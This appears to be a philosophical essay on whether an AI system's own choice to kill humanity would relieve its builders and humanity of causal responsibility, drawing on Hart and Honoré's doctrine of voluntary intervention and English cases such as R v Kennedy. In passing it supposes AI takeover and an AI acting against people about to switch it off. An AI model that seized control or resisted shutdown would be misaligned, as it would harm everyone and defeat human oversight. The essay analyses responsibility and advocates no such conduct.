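# Whether an AI's own choices would break humanity's causal responsibility for an AI takeover

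## The question and the ideas it needs

In an AI takeover, AI systems acting on goals that no human gave them take control from humanity. In the worst case, everybody dies. Suppose people build an AI system, and it decides that it would do better without them and kills them all. Did humanity cause its own extinction, or did another agent kill humanity?

Either answer can seem obvious. If humans had never built the system, nobody would have died, and the builders may well have known the danger. Yet people usually say that the killer caused a death, not someone whose earlier actions made the killing possible. Suppose a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up to murder someone. Hardly anyone would say that the doctor caused the victim's death, even though the death depended on the doctor's mistake. The example comes from the legal philosopher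 Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Decades earlier, Honoré and H. L. A. Hart had written a book of the same title (1959, second edition 1985). One of its main claims is that a later act normally becomes the cause of a harm if it is free, deliberate and informed, and if it exploits or completes what somebody else began. Earlier contributors then no longer count as having caused the harm. Such an act is a voluntary intervention. Whether this doctrine relieves humanity of causal responsibility for an AI takeover depends partly on whether anything an AI does could be free, deliberate and informed in the required sense (it is disputed whether an AI even "decides" anything). It also depends on whether the AI's choice can relieve people of responsibility when that choice was the very danger they foresaw.

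### Why it matters whether extinction is self-inflicted

Researchers commonly sort the possible causes of extinction by origin. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh loosely groups them into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and anthropogenic ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. An AI takeover fits this scheme awkwardly. It is anthropogenic because humans made the system, but unlike a physics accident, it involves a second agent, or something that looks like one, between the human actions and the catastrophe.

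The difference matters a great deal to some writers. The philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, lists artificial intelligence among the dangers to humanity's survival and asks how much such dangers matter on the moral theory of Thomas Aquinas. The published version, *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), concerns extinction that humans bring on themselves. Riedener argues that by driving itself extinct, humanity would fail completely to fulfil the nature God gave it, would commit "a radical form of hubris", and would lose its cosmological significance. An asteroid could also cause that last loss, but the charges of failure and hubris make sense only if the extinction is in some way humanity's own doing. If the AI's choice breaks the causal connection, humanity's extinction looks less like suicide and more like murder,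 though humanity's arrogance may have contributed to it.

The same idea can be stated without theology. Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power while still immature. Sandberg accepts Ord's suggestion that self-preservation is a virtue in a civilization, because a civilization must survive to have any other virtues. If humanity built the thing that destroyed it, that might reveal something about its character, whereas destruction by an asteroid that nobody could have deflected would not.

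Both arguments treat humanity as something that can act. Riedener assumes this. Sandberg defends the idea in principle but doubts that humanity has much autonomy at present, because its institutions have too little control over what states do. So the statement "humanity caused its own extinction" makes two claims: that certain people caused it, and that their actions count as humanity's, even though most humans will never have trained an AI system. Hart and Honoré's doctrine applies first to those people. But if it excuses them, it probably excuses the collective too, since the AI's intervention would come after everything humans had done, separately or together.

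Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, distinguishes cases of extinction by whether the source is human or non-human, whether people cause it or passively allow it, and whether they do so intentionally. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On her reading, only two of the usual reasons against extinction count, namely that existing people would suffer or die and that they would undergo psychological trauma. The loss of future generations and of civilization does not count in itself. For such a contractualist, then, deaths of the same kind are equally bad for the people who die, whoever caused them. The causal question can still affect who has wronged whom, since an asteroid that causes extinction wrongs nobody.

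The question is useful before a takeover, since nobody would be left afterwards to investigate who was responsible. It matters to people who want to know how to describe what they would be doing if they built such a system and it then took over.

### A blocked path beside a canal

An example in Honoré's encyclopedia entry can illustrate most of the ideas. Somebody wrongfully blocks a footpath, say by dumping rubble on it. A woman walking home has to take a more dangerous route along a canal and ends up in the water, injured.

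A *but-for condition* is something without which the harm would not have happened. Without the rubble she would have walked home dry, so the dumping of the rubble qualifies, as do the digging of the canal and her own decision to go out. Lawyers like the test because it is simple and usually reliable for ruling things out, but it has a well-known problem with cases where two causes are each enough. If two hunters independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment, he would have died even if one of them had not fired, so the test implies that neither hunter caused his death. Hart and Honoré therefore preferred a more exact condition, which the legal scholar Richard Wright later named NESS. Under this condition, a factor contributes causally if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Each bullet is a necessary element of a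 sufficient set that leaves out the other bullet, so each hunter contributed.

A developer, meaning the company or group that trains and releases an AI system, may say that a rival would have built the same thing a few months later. Honoré describes a victim who takes a lethal dose of poison but is fatally wounded before it can work. The wound, not the poison, counts as the cause of death. Leaving aside for now any choice the AI makes, the developer whose system actually kills everyone is in the position of the person who inflicted the wound. Humanity as a whole cannot use the developer's excuse, because there would be no takeover if no human built AI.

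However, an outcome has many conditions. People who ask for *the* cause want someone to select from them, and the right selection depends on their purpose. Honoré distinguishes three uses of the notion of cause. A person making predictions needs the whole set of conditions that together lead to injuries at canals. A person explaining what happened picks out the condition that best accounts for it, and that choice depends on their interests. An engineer might mention a missing railing, while a detective would mention a man running away. John Gardner, in a draft entry also titled *Causation in the Law*, observes that a physicist and a political scientist would give quite different answers if asked what brought down the World Trade Center towers in 2001. The third use is attributive and concerns which outcomes belong to an agent as part of that agent's impact on the world.

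"Did humanity cause its own extinction?" is an attributive question. An engineer trying to prevent a takeover needs the full list of conditions and can ignore this question. The same kind of question arises about credit. A student who passes an exam may have needed parents, teachers, a doctor and a grant, but the success is still the student's in particular. Honoré thought that people would lose part of their sense of personal identity if they had to share each success and failure with everyone who had made it possible.

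Lawyers in English-speaking countries divide their inquiry into two stages. In the first, *cause in fact*, a court considers whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm, usually by applying the but-for test. In the second, *legal* or *proximate cause*, it considers whether the contribution was of the right kind for responsibility. Dumping the rubble counts as a cause in fact however the woman ended up in the water, but how she got there matters a great deal at the second stage. If she fell in, Honoré is willing to call the obstruction the cause of her injury, since it exposed her to a risk she would not otherwise have run. If a passer-by deliberately threw her in, he finds it natural to attribute the injury to the passer-by instead.

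Some theorists accept *causal minimalism*, the view that only the first stage, factual contribution, concerns causation, and that any further limit on responsibility is a matter of policy or morality. Gardner complains that the usual labels bias the dispute by making the second stage sound less factual than the first, even though courts with juries leave both to the jury as questions of fact.

When the passer-by throws the woman in, lawyers say that his act *breaks the chain of causation*. (They also call it a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act coming in between, or a superseding cause.) The physical sequence has no gap. The rubble sent her to the canal, the man came upon her there and threw her in, and she hit the water. The rubble is as much a but-for condition as it was when she fell by herself. Honoré says explicitly that nobody thinks of such breaks as physical gaps.

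Someone who wants to know why she was in the water traces the causes back until he reaches a deliberate act aimed at putting her there. He stops there because that act explains the outcome so well. The rubble remains part of the explanation as a condition, but no longer counts as a cause. Gardner sets out this reasoning and then challenges its weak point by asking why, even granting that the explanation must include the later contribution, adding it should take anything away from the earlier one. Hart and Honoré's principles are meant to answer that question, but their critics doubt that they succeed.

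So a person who says that an AI's choice broke the chain is making a claim about whose deed the deaths were. That person can still accept that an unbroken physical path runs from the developer's computers to the last human death, and that humans contributed to the deaths. Gardner lists "occasioning", "permitting", "facilitating" and "enabling" among the words that lawyers use for contributions they hesitate to call causing, and some of these would surely still apply to what the humans did.

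### Causal responsibility, blame and liability

"Responsible" has at least three senses that matter here. An agent is *causally responsible* for an outcome if the outcome can be attributed to that agent as its cause. An agent is *blameworthy* for an outcome if they deserve reproach for it. An agent is *legally liable* for an outcome if a court can punish them or order them to pay for it. In an ordinary stabbing, the same person is all three, so the senses are easy to confuse.

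An employer's liability for an employee's wrong is the standard example of legal responsibility that doesn't depend on causation. If a van driver carelessly injures a cyclist on a delivery round, the driver's employer has to pay. Honoré explains that the employer is responsible because the law makes him bear the risk that his employees will cause injuries, whether he likes it or not, and not because he caused the injury himself. Gardner adds that it makes no difference whether the employer contributed in any way to the employee's wrong. A statute could likewise make developers pay for whatever damage their systems did, and its existence would not be evidence that the developers had caused the damage. It is also possible to cause harm without being legally responsible for it. Modern law attaches legal responsibility only to human beings and to "juristic persons" such as corporations and states,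 so an AI system that is neither could not be liable for any harm it caused.

Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. Gardner imagines a man who pulls a trigger under coercion. The coercion may reduce or remove his culpability, but he contributes as much to causing the death as he would have without the threat.

For a takeover, the most important possibility is that someone is to blame without having caused the harm. The person who dumped rubble on the path behaved badly even if it was the passer-by who caused the injury. In *Endangering humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes an international crime of "postericide", which people would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. She counts AI among the technologies that might go wrong on such a scale, although her worked cases concern the climate.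 She takes human-made dangers seriously partly because people can control them. They could do much now to prevent a nuclear war, but little about an asteroid already on its way. Under her definition the offence lies in creating the danger, whether or not anyone dies, so nothing that an AI later chose could undo it. A developer who recklessly built a system fit to kill everyone could be guilty of postericide even if Hart and Honoré's doctrine made the AI the sole cause of the extinction.

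### Why look at court cases

Humanity's responsibility for its own end is a moral question, but court cases may help answer it. Hart and Honoré claimed that when courts decide what caused what, they apply the ordinary concept of causation that people use outside the law. If they are right, a reported case is an unusually careful example of ordinary causal thinking. Michael Moore, who wrote a more recent version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, gives a separate reason for consulting cases. He argues that philosophers can usefully compare their answers to causal puzzles with judges' answers, because judges have no philosophical theory to defend and their decisions affect real people.

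Still, a court's ruling does not settle the moral question. Moore calls human law "inherently parochial", unlike morality, because it depends partly on the history of institutions and so varies from place to place. According to Gardner, academic causal minimalists have influenced the courts, which now more readily treat all sorts of questions as questions of "proximate cause", whether or not they are causal. He does not think this shows that the minimalists are right, but it creates a difficulty for Hart and Honoré's use of the cases, because a ruling is evidence of ordinary causal thought only where the judge was actually thinking about causation.

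Often the judge was thinking about something else, such as the purpose of a legal rule. Honoré's example is a rule requiring factory owners to fence their machinery. An owner puts up no fence, and a workman suffers psychological harm from the noise. A proper fence would have muffled the noise enough to prevent the harm, so the missing fence is a but-for condition of it, and no later agent has intervened. The workman's claim still fails, because the rule was meant to keep people's bodies away from machines, not to protect them from noise.

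## The forest fire: why a later deliberate act is treated as the cause

Hart and Honoré illustrate their doctrine with a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to flicker out when B, who is not working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them. The fire spreads and the forest burns down. According to Hart and Honoré, B caused the forest fire and A did not, even if A threw the cigarette intending to burn the forest down.

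Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, pairs this with another of their examples. One man hits another, who falls to the ground stunned and bruised, and at that moment a tree crashes down and kills him. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death. There is no second agent in this case, and the tree is treated as the cause of death because its falling just then was an extraordinary coincidence. In the forest fire, the petrol is treated as the cause instead of the cigarette because B chose to make use of the flames.

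The difference matters when the earlier agent can foresee what will happen. Suppose an attacker ties up his victim and leaves him where a heavy tree will probably fall within half an hour, and the attacker has reason to think so. The tree falls and kills the victim. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester 2017) quotes Hart and Honoré as saying that this death is no coincidence. So foresight can make the attacker the cause when a tree intervenes, but it is not always enough when a person does. A developer who foresaw a takeover would therefore be more likely to count as its cause if the AI resembled the falling tree than if it resembled B.

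### How one cause displaces another

Hart and Honoré start from but-for conditions, leaving aside cases like that of the two hunters. A forest fire has many such conditions, including the oxygen in the air. They think people ordinarily count only voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes. A condition is abnormal if it does not belong to "the usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". Oxygen is normal in a forest, so it is a mere condition of the fire. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, its presence could be the cause of a fire.

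What counts as abnormal depends partly on who is asking. In one of their examples, an Indian peasant says a drought caused a famine, while the World Food authority says the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves. The officials expect the government to keep reserves because they compare India with other countries, but the peasant has no such expectation.

A voluntary act or abnormal condition then counts as a cause unless something later displaces it. (Hart and Honoré say that the later event "negatives" the causal connection.) It would be simple to say that only the last such act or condition before the harm is its cause, but they reject this. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is a cause of its loss, even though the thief acts later. Lipton reconstructs their rules roughly as follows:

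- A later voluntary act displaces an earlier act if the later agent intends to exploit the situation that the earlier act created. The exception is where the earlier act provides an opportunity of a kind that, as everyone knows, people commonly exploit.
- A later but-for condition displaces an earlier act or abnormal event if the later one is independent and abnormal, or if the two together make an unlikely coincidence. The exception is where the earlier agent foresaw it.

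The rule about exploitation covers B's petrol, because he meant to use the flames and people with petrol do not commonly look for small fires to pour it on. The rule about coincidence covers the tree. The exception for commonly exploited opportunities is close to the foreseen-risk exception, which could easily apply to a developer who had publicly warned about takeovers.

The rules can protect people who are far guiltier than a careless smoker. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on causation in the law, Moore describes a man who sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates. He is practically certain that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger sees the bomb and relights the fuse for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. The guard dies in just the way the bomber expected, yet on the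 standard doctrine the bomber did not legally cause the death.

Timing matters too, because a condition that already exists when an agent acts does not displace the agent as the cause, however strange it is. Suppose a careless driver runs a man over and the man dies. If a tree fell on him afterwards, on the way to hospital, the tree displaces the driver as the cause of his death. If the tree fell on him just before the accident and left him too badly hurt to survive it, the driver still caused his death. An unusual goal that an AI system already had when its developer released it would be a condition of this sort. What the system did later in pursuit of the goal might displace the developer, but only if it was a voluntary act or an unforeseen abnormality.

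### Why stop at B?

B presumably had reasons for what he did, perhaps a quarrel with the landowner. An investigator could ask about the quarrel, and then about whatever started it, so it is not obvious why the search for a cause should end with B.

Hart and Honoré's answer relies on what people find satisfying in an explanation. On their view, as Dray (1986) presents it in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, people ordinarily think of a cause as something that intrudes into a settled state of affairs. Deliberate acts fit this notion especially well. If a man knows that a hurricane is coming and weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, and the roof then collapses, the weak roof and the wind are together enough to explain the collapse. But an investigator will usually trace it back to the man who weakened the roof, and will be reluctant to trace it any further.

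This does not mean that the man's act had no causes. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams held a strong version of the principle, the "autonomy doctrine", on which responsibility for a result lies with the last person to exercise autonomy in the matter, along with any accomplices. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, quotes his denial that this was "a scientific theory about the universe". Williams accepted that scientists study human behaviour as the effect of causes, but he thought that people assigning responsibility should treat an individual's will as the prime cause of what that individual does. If he was right, a complete technical account of why an AI chose to kill everyone would not be enough to show that its makers were the cause, since complete accounts of human choices may be possible too.

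Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to stop at B. He says people's sense of identity depends partly on not having to share everything they do with those who made it possible, and gives the example of a student who passes an exam. Hart and Honoré similarly think that respect for persons would weaken if people could not see themselves as "the separate authors of the changes we make in the world".

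The argument applies to failures as much as successes. If the result is the student's own doing, then the fire is B's own doing. By the same reasoning, a developer who disclaimed responsibility for an AI's freely chosen killings could not take credit for its freely chosen good deeds.

The argument less clearly supports this particular limit. A student who did much more than the teacher can have a special claim to a result even if the teacher also helped to cause it. Simester also argues that physical causation alone already separates one agent from another. During the filming of *The Crow*, the actor Michael Massee fired the prop gun that killed Brandon Lee, which had been prepared incorrectly. Massee was not at fault, but he caused the death, and this is a fact about him and not about anybody else on the set. If physical causation can support identity in this way, Honoré still has to explain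 why people also need a rule that stops earlier contributors from counting as causes.

### Is the rule too vague?

Critics complain that the criteria are too vague to decide controversial cases. Honoré's entry gives an example in which a motorist negligently injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats the injury wrongly. Hart and Honoré would ask whether the hospital's mistake was so abnormal that the motorist did not cause its effects. The critics would rather ask openly whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of its mistakes. In their view, a court that claims to find an abnormal intervention is really deciding to restrict liability.

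Dray shows how values enter even judgments that somebody acted voluntarily. A threat to shoot B might coerce B into pouring the petrol, but a threat to frown would not, and the difference surely depends on how much is at stake. Historians make similar judgments. N. A. Graebner argued that the United States caused the Mexican War of 1846. As the stronger power, it could have increased the pressure, moderated its demands or let things drift, while Mexico could only fight or capitulate. Graebner thought that national honour ruled out capitulation, so his causal conclusion depends on taking that claim of honour seriously.

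Hart and Honoré reply that saying someone caused a harm gives a reason for holding them responsible, but is not the same as holding them responsible. They mention a New York rule under which a person who negligently started a fire that spread along a row of houses was liable only for the first neighbouring house. A court can limit liability in this way as a matter of policy, but the same person still caused the rest of the damage. Dray accepts this much. Values help to settle whether an act was voluntary, but nobody has to decide who was responsible before deciding who caused what.

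This seems to answer the charge that causal judgments are disguised verdicts, though the criteria are still vague. But people can often sort cases reliably without being able to state the principles they are using, and Lipton thinks they do this with causes and conditions. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds Hart and Honoré's principles of abnormality and choice empirically well-founded, and uses psychological experiments to make them more precise. This supports the intuition about the forest fire, which most people probably share, more than it supports intuitions about an AI takeover, because nobody has had any practice at judging such cases.

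### Does explaining the fire settle who is responsible?

Honoré's entry reports that some critics see no good reason to use criteria for explaining events to decide who is responsible for them. On this view, even if B's act best explains the fire, that doesn't settle whom to hold responsible. The entry cites Jeremy Waldron for the worry that using those criteria could make someone liable for massive losses because of a moment's carelessness.

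Jane Stapleton objects to the explanation itself. According to Gardner's draft for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks Hart and Honoré's proposal belongs to the study of how people talk about causes, not to the study of causation. People may mention B and leave out A, just as they leave out the oxygen, because mentioning B is more helpful. In *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law*, Stapleton recommends reserving the word for a single kind of inquiry, which compares the actual world with a hypothetical one to find out what role a factor played. Under this test, if B would not have lit a fire of his own that evening without A's cigarette, the cigarette played a role, and there is nothing further to find out about causation.

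Dray's article suggests a reply to the complaint about carrying criteria over. Investigators might trace a plane crash to a mechanical fault, and the fault to a negligent mechanic, then learn that the pilot could have corrected the fault by a known procedure but failed to. Dray thinks it would be a mistake to say that the mechanic explains the crash while the pilot is responsible for it. If people assigning responsibility can stop at the pilot's failure, so can people who only want an explanation, and the explanation that stopped at the mechanic needs revising. On his view there is only one kind of causal judgment, which people make for different purposes, so Hart and Honoré don't have to justify a step from one kind to another.

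Dray's argument does little to answer Waldron, who worries about what should follow from a causal judgment. Lipton's account of explanation raises a further difficulty, because he points out that a request for a cause usually contains a contrast. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not countries that had reserves. Both explanations are right because they answer different questions.

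The same applies to the forest fire. B's act explains why the flames spread when they were about to die out. A's cigarette helps explain why this forest burned while the next one did not, assuming that nobody dropped a cigarette there. In a takeover, the AI's choice might explain why the system killed people instead of obeying them, and the decision to build it might explain why humanity died out when it would otherwise have survived. If attribution simply follows explanation, the doctrine can't give one answer until someone specifies which contrast matters.

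### Why should adding B subtract A?

Gardner uses the case of a stabbed man to question whether adding a later cause to an explanation lets us subtract an earlier one. A stabs the man, who would survive if he reached hospital, but a bridge collapses under his ambulance and he drowns. We have to mention the bridge to explain how he came to drown, but it does not follow that we can leave out the stabbing, which is why he was in the ambulance.

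As Gardner reads them, Hart and Honoré think that an outcome can have any number of contributions but only a limited number of causes that explain it. On this view, an investigator working backwards from the drowning stops at the first new and independent cause. Gardner asks in what sense the bridge's collapse was independent, given that the man was on the bridge because of the stabbing. The collapse wasn't coordinated with the attack, but the claim was only that each caused the death. Calling the collapse "independent" in reply may just assume that it displaces the stabbing. The same objection applies to calling B's act independent, since B needed A's flames.

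Gardner considers whether the doctrine is really about risk. A wrongdoer may have to bear only some of the risks of what others do afterwards. In most legal systems, a wrongdoer is more likely to remain responsible when a rescuer is grossly incompetent or a victim reacts aberrantly than when a police officer who has come to investigate the wrongdoer's burglary steals something. Gardner explains this by arguing that people bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they merely give others an opportunity to do, which is not a causal distinction. He concludes that the doctrine concerns a causal chain, but that the law sometimes chooses the limits of causal responsibility on grounds of risk.

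Gardner's distinction could matter in a takeover. People who are about to switch an AI off may give it a reason to act against them, at least if it has goals it could not pursue while off. People who connect it to a power grid give it an opportunity. On the hybrid view, the same killing might be more attributable to humans in one case than in the other, even if the AI chose it equally freely in both.

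### The open lift shaft

Lipton accepts that later acts sometimes displace earlier ones as causes, but thinks Hart and Honoré apply this idea too broadly. In one of their own cases, a defendant negligently left a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knew the lift was not there pretended to be the operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. The plaintiff did so and was injured. Hart and Honoré's rules imply that the lad's trick displaced the negligence as the cause. Lipton agrees that the lad deserves the blame, and that perhaps nobody should hold the defendant responsible, but he still thinks leaving the shaft open was a cause of the injury.

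This seems especially plausible if the lad was an opportunist who would have done no harm if the shaft had been closed. If he was determined to do harm and would almost certainly have found another way, Lipton would no longer call the open shaft a cause. The two cases differ in how much the negligence affected the likelihood of harm. Lipton therefore proposes that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect, and must also be a difference between what happened and a relevant contrasting case. People usually judge the likelihood by taking as given everything up to the time of the act, and after that only the normal course of events. They also include anything abnormal that the agent foresaw.

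This standard works well for the falling tree, because a bruising blow is unlikely to kill anyone unless a tree happens to fall. The forest fire is harder. Dropping a lighted cigarette into bracken makes a forest fire more likely, so by the same standard A looks like a cause. But the particular flames he started were dying, and nobody would expect them to spread without B. The answer depends on how much detail people include when they judge the likelihood, and Lipton admits he has no precise rule for this.

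*Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the philosopher Joel Feinberg's alternative to Hart and Honoré's principle. Feinberg's proposal, which is close to Lipton's, is that the more expectable human behaviour is, the less likely it is to displace an earlier cause, even if it is voluntary. Both proposals make it easier to treat a developer as a cause of the harm if it released a system that was fairly likely to turn on people, and harder if the release did not change the odds. If a rival was about to release an equally dangerous system, Lipton's test suggests that neither company's release caused the extinction, although humanity's building of such systems did.

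Defenders of Hart and Honoré can point to the woman whom a passer-by throws into the canal. Even if the rubble on the path greatly raised her chance of ending up in the water, it still seems natural to attribute her injury to the passer-by. Lipton could agree but insist that the rubble was *a* cause. His lift shaft case makes it hard to say that the defendant's negligence was no cause at all, though it does not show that the injury should be attributed to the defendant as much as to the lad.

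### Moore's denial that intervening causes exist

Moore makes a more radical objection in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). He argues that if lawyers use causal concepts to decide who is liable, those concepts should refer to a relation that exists independently of anyone's judgment. He concludes that there is no genuine distinction between intervening causes and others, a conclusion Beebee discusses in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (2013). On this view, B's decision to pour the petrol was an event like any other, with causes of its own, including his reasons, so it could not be one of the "literal fresh causal starts" needed to break a causal chain.

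Moore instead thinks that causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes through more events, eventually petering out like ripples in a pond. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a but-for condition of somebody losing business today, but it is too remote to count as a cause of the loss. This might explain why later agents often seem to matter more than earlier ones, since there are usually fewer events between them and the harm.

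On this view, A contributed to the forest fire, perhaps slightly less than B, even though B acted freely. An AI takeover would be similar. If the AI killed everyone within a week of its release, its developer would presumably bear more causal responsibility than if the AI had waited fifty years, however freely it chose.

Beebee agrees with Moore that intervening causes are not a real kind, but argues that Moore's replacement, causation that fades by degrees, fails. Nobody can count the events between a cause and an effect. A wedding is an event, but so is each hymn, each verse and each step the bride takes. People also recognise causes that have lasted through an enormous number of events. For example, a 1975 New Zealand statute lets a tribunal consider whether government policies dating back as far as 1840 have harmed Maori claimants. Yet Moore wants causation to fade within a single streetcar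 journey, so that a driver's early speeding does not cause an injury when a tree later falls on the car. Beebee sees no way to devise a measure that fits both cases. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, likewise concludes that causation by degrees produces counterintuitive results.

Simester agrees with Moore that choices have causes, but thinks Moore should be asking whether *A* caused B's choice. He compares an autonomous person's decision, when someone else has only created an opportunity, to a ping-pong ball dropped into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. Whoever drops the ball influences where it goes at first, but so many other forces act on it that they have no control over which channel it enters. A threat can be different, because fear may dominate the decision. A simpler agent can be different too. The responses of Pavlov's dog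 might well be a direct effect of what somebody did to it.

Simester also thinks the phrase "breaking the chain" is backwards. In a New Zealand case, a man beat a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide drowned her. No continuous physical process led from his punch to her drowning, so the court had to decide whether to bridge the gap. It did, because a tide is an ordinary thing to expect. Simester holds that when a free agent intervenes, the rule against bridging the gap rests on norms, not metaphysics. Where a direct physical chain exists, no later act can sever it. In another case, a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. People dropped the victim twice on the way to treatment, and the medical officer treated him wrongly, but the stabbing still caused his death because he was bleeding from the wound when he died.

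The forest fire doesn't fit this account well. A's flames presumably set the petrol alight, so a continuous physical process seems to run from the cigarette to the burning forest. Simester could say that A's influence had petered out by the time B arrived, but B still needed a flame and used A's.

### What A still has to answer for

On Hart and Honoré's view, A still caused the small fire in the bracken, just as the attacker caused the bruises, though not the death. A may also have *occasioned* the forest fire, their term for a weaker relation than causing. If an AI's choice displaced its developer as the cause of a takeover, the developer would still have caused the AI to exist and caused any harm it did before anything like a voluntary act.

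Simester's view allows different answers for different purposes. He imagines a man who beats another unconscious in a dangerous part of a city, foreseeing that a member of a rival gang may find the victim. A gang member does, and shoots the victim dead. Criminal courts generally say that the attacker did not kill the victim, but civil courts would typically make the attacker pay for the death. If the limit rests on norms, these answers need not contradict each other. But anyone who says that an AI's choice would relieve humans of causal responsibility has to say which norms they rely on. For Moore, A contributed to some degree, and Beebee's objections leave it unclear how anyone could work out the degree.

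A causal minimalist would say that A's cigarette and B's petrol both contributed to the fire, and that the case raises no further question of causation, including whether B broke the chain. The remaining question is what A must answer for, and Moore's entry describes several ways minimalists have tried to settle it. Henry Edgerton, an American legal scholar writing in the 1920s, wanted courts to balance such things as the need for deterrence against the unfairness of surprising someone with liability. Some economists would place liability on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

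Gardner thinks the minimalists have drawn the line in the wrong place. Whether A started the flames or fed them is a question about the kind of causal contribution he made, even if showing why that kind should matter takes a further argument. Minimalists also have fewer reasons to limit responsibility in an extinction than in a fire, because courts could not deter or compensate anyone afterwards, and developers who had foreseen a takeover could hardly complain that being held responsible surprised them. A minimalist can still hold that the AI's choice reduces its makers' responsibility, but would have to defend this as a moral claim, because on the minimalist view the humans contributed to the deaths whatever the AI chose.

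## The heroin syringe: which acts are free, deliberate and informed, and whether an AI's could be

B is easy to accept as a free agent in the forest fire example because nothing suggests that he is ill, afraid or mistaken. Real people may be any of these, and judges have had to decide which of their acts can still break the chain of causation. The leading English decision is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007).

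On 10 September 1996 Kennedy visited a room in his hostel where Marco Bosque and Andrew Cody were drinking. According to Cody, Bosque wanted "a bit to make him sleep", and Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and gave Bosque the syringe. Bosque injected himself and handed it back, and Kennedy left. Bosque, heavily intoxicated by opiates and alcohol, then inhaled the contents of his stomach and died. Middle Temple's *Respondent's Bundle*, a set of papers for a mock appeal, reprints the House of Lords' report on the case, which gives these agreed facts.

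A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter, and he received five years for the manslaughter. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 1998, and again in 2005 after the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back. The court then asked the House of Lords, at that time the country's highest court, when someone who helps to supply a dangerous drug is guilty of manslaughter if another person freely and voluntarily takes it and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never," as quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026).

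To prove manslaughter, the prosecution needed an unlawful act by Kennedy that caused the death. Supplying heroin was unlawful, but the Lords held that Bosque's choice came between the supply and the death. The prosecution's remaining argument was that Kennedy had administered the heroin himself, by preparing the syringe and handing it over for immediate use. The Lords rejected this too. *Causing trouble* (2007), a New Zealand commentary on the case, quotes their reason, which was that the injection "was his act" because Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to inject himself when he could have refused.

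If Cody's account is right, Kennedy knew that the heroin might kill Bosque, but this did not make him the cause of the death. Bosque committed no crime and apparently did not want to die. So an act can break the causal chain even if the person who does it is not wicked and does not aim at the harm.

Lord Bingham, delivering the Lords' opinion, wrote that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. He excepted the young, people who for any reason are not fully responsible for their actions, and the vulnerable, as well as cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Someone who unknowingly eats a meal that another person has poisoned, for example, has not made an informed decision to take the poison.

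### Whose act, and how much they must know

Helping someone as they act does not necessarily make the act shared. In an earlier case, Rogers held a belt round a friend's arm as a tourniquet while the friend injected himself and died. The Lords said the courts had been wrong to convict Rogers of manslaughter, but they left open the possibility that two people could administer a drug together. The Court of Appeal's *R v Burgess* (2008) discusses one possible example. Jeffrey Byram filled a syringe for a friend, found a vein and laid the tip of the needle on the skin, and on his account the friend pressed the plunger. The judges thought a jury could have found that the two had acted jointly. They still quashed Byram's conviction, because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken understanding of the law.

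How much a person must know is harder to say, and the courts disagreed about it for years in the case of Benjamin Field. Field began a relationship with Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, who believed it was a loving one. Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour, and during 2015 Field secretly drugged him and tried to convince him that he was developing dementia. Farquhar died that October, probably from a combination of whisky and a sedative. At the murder trial, the judge told the jury that they could treat Field giving Farquhar the whisky as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him, and the jury convicted Field.

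In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the swimmer relies on the promise for his safety, whereas people who drink in company do not usually rely on their companions to rescue them. In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It held that Farquhar fully understood the act of drinking whisky and that Field's secret intention did not change that act. The Supreme Court later agreed unanimously and confirmed that *Kennedy* remains good law, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

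By this standard, an informed agent has to understand what it is doing, but does not have to know what others hope it will do. An AI system could make an informed choice to kill people without knowing why its developer built it or what its developer secretly wanted. But a system that released a real pathogen because it believed it was in a simulation and nobody would die would be more like the person who eats the poisoned meal.

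### Deliberate acts that do not break the chain

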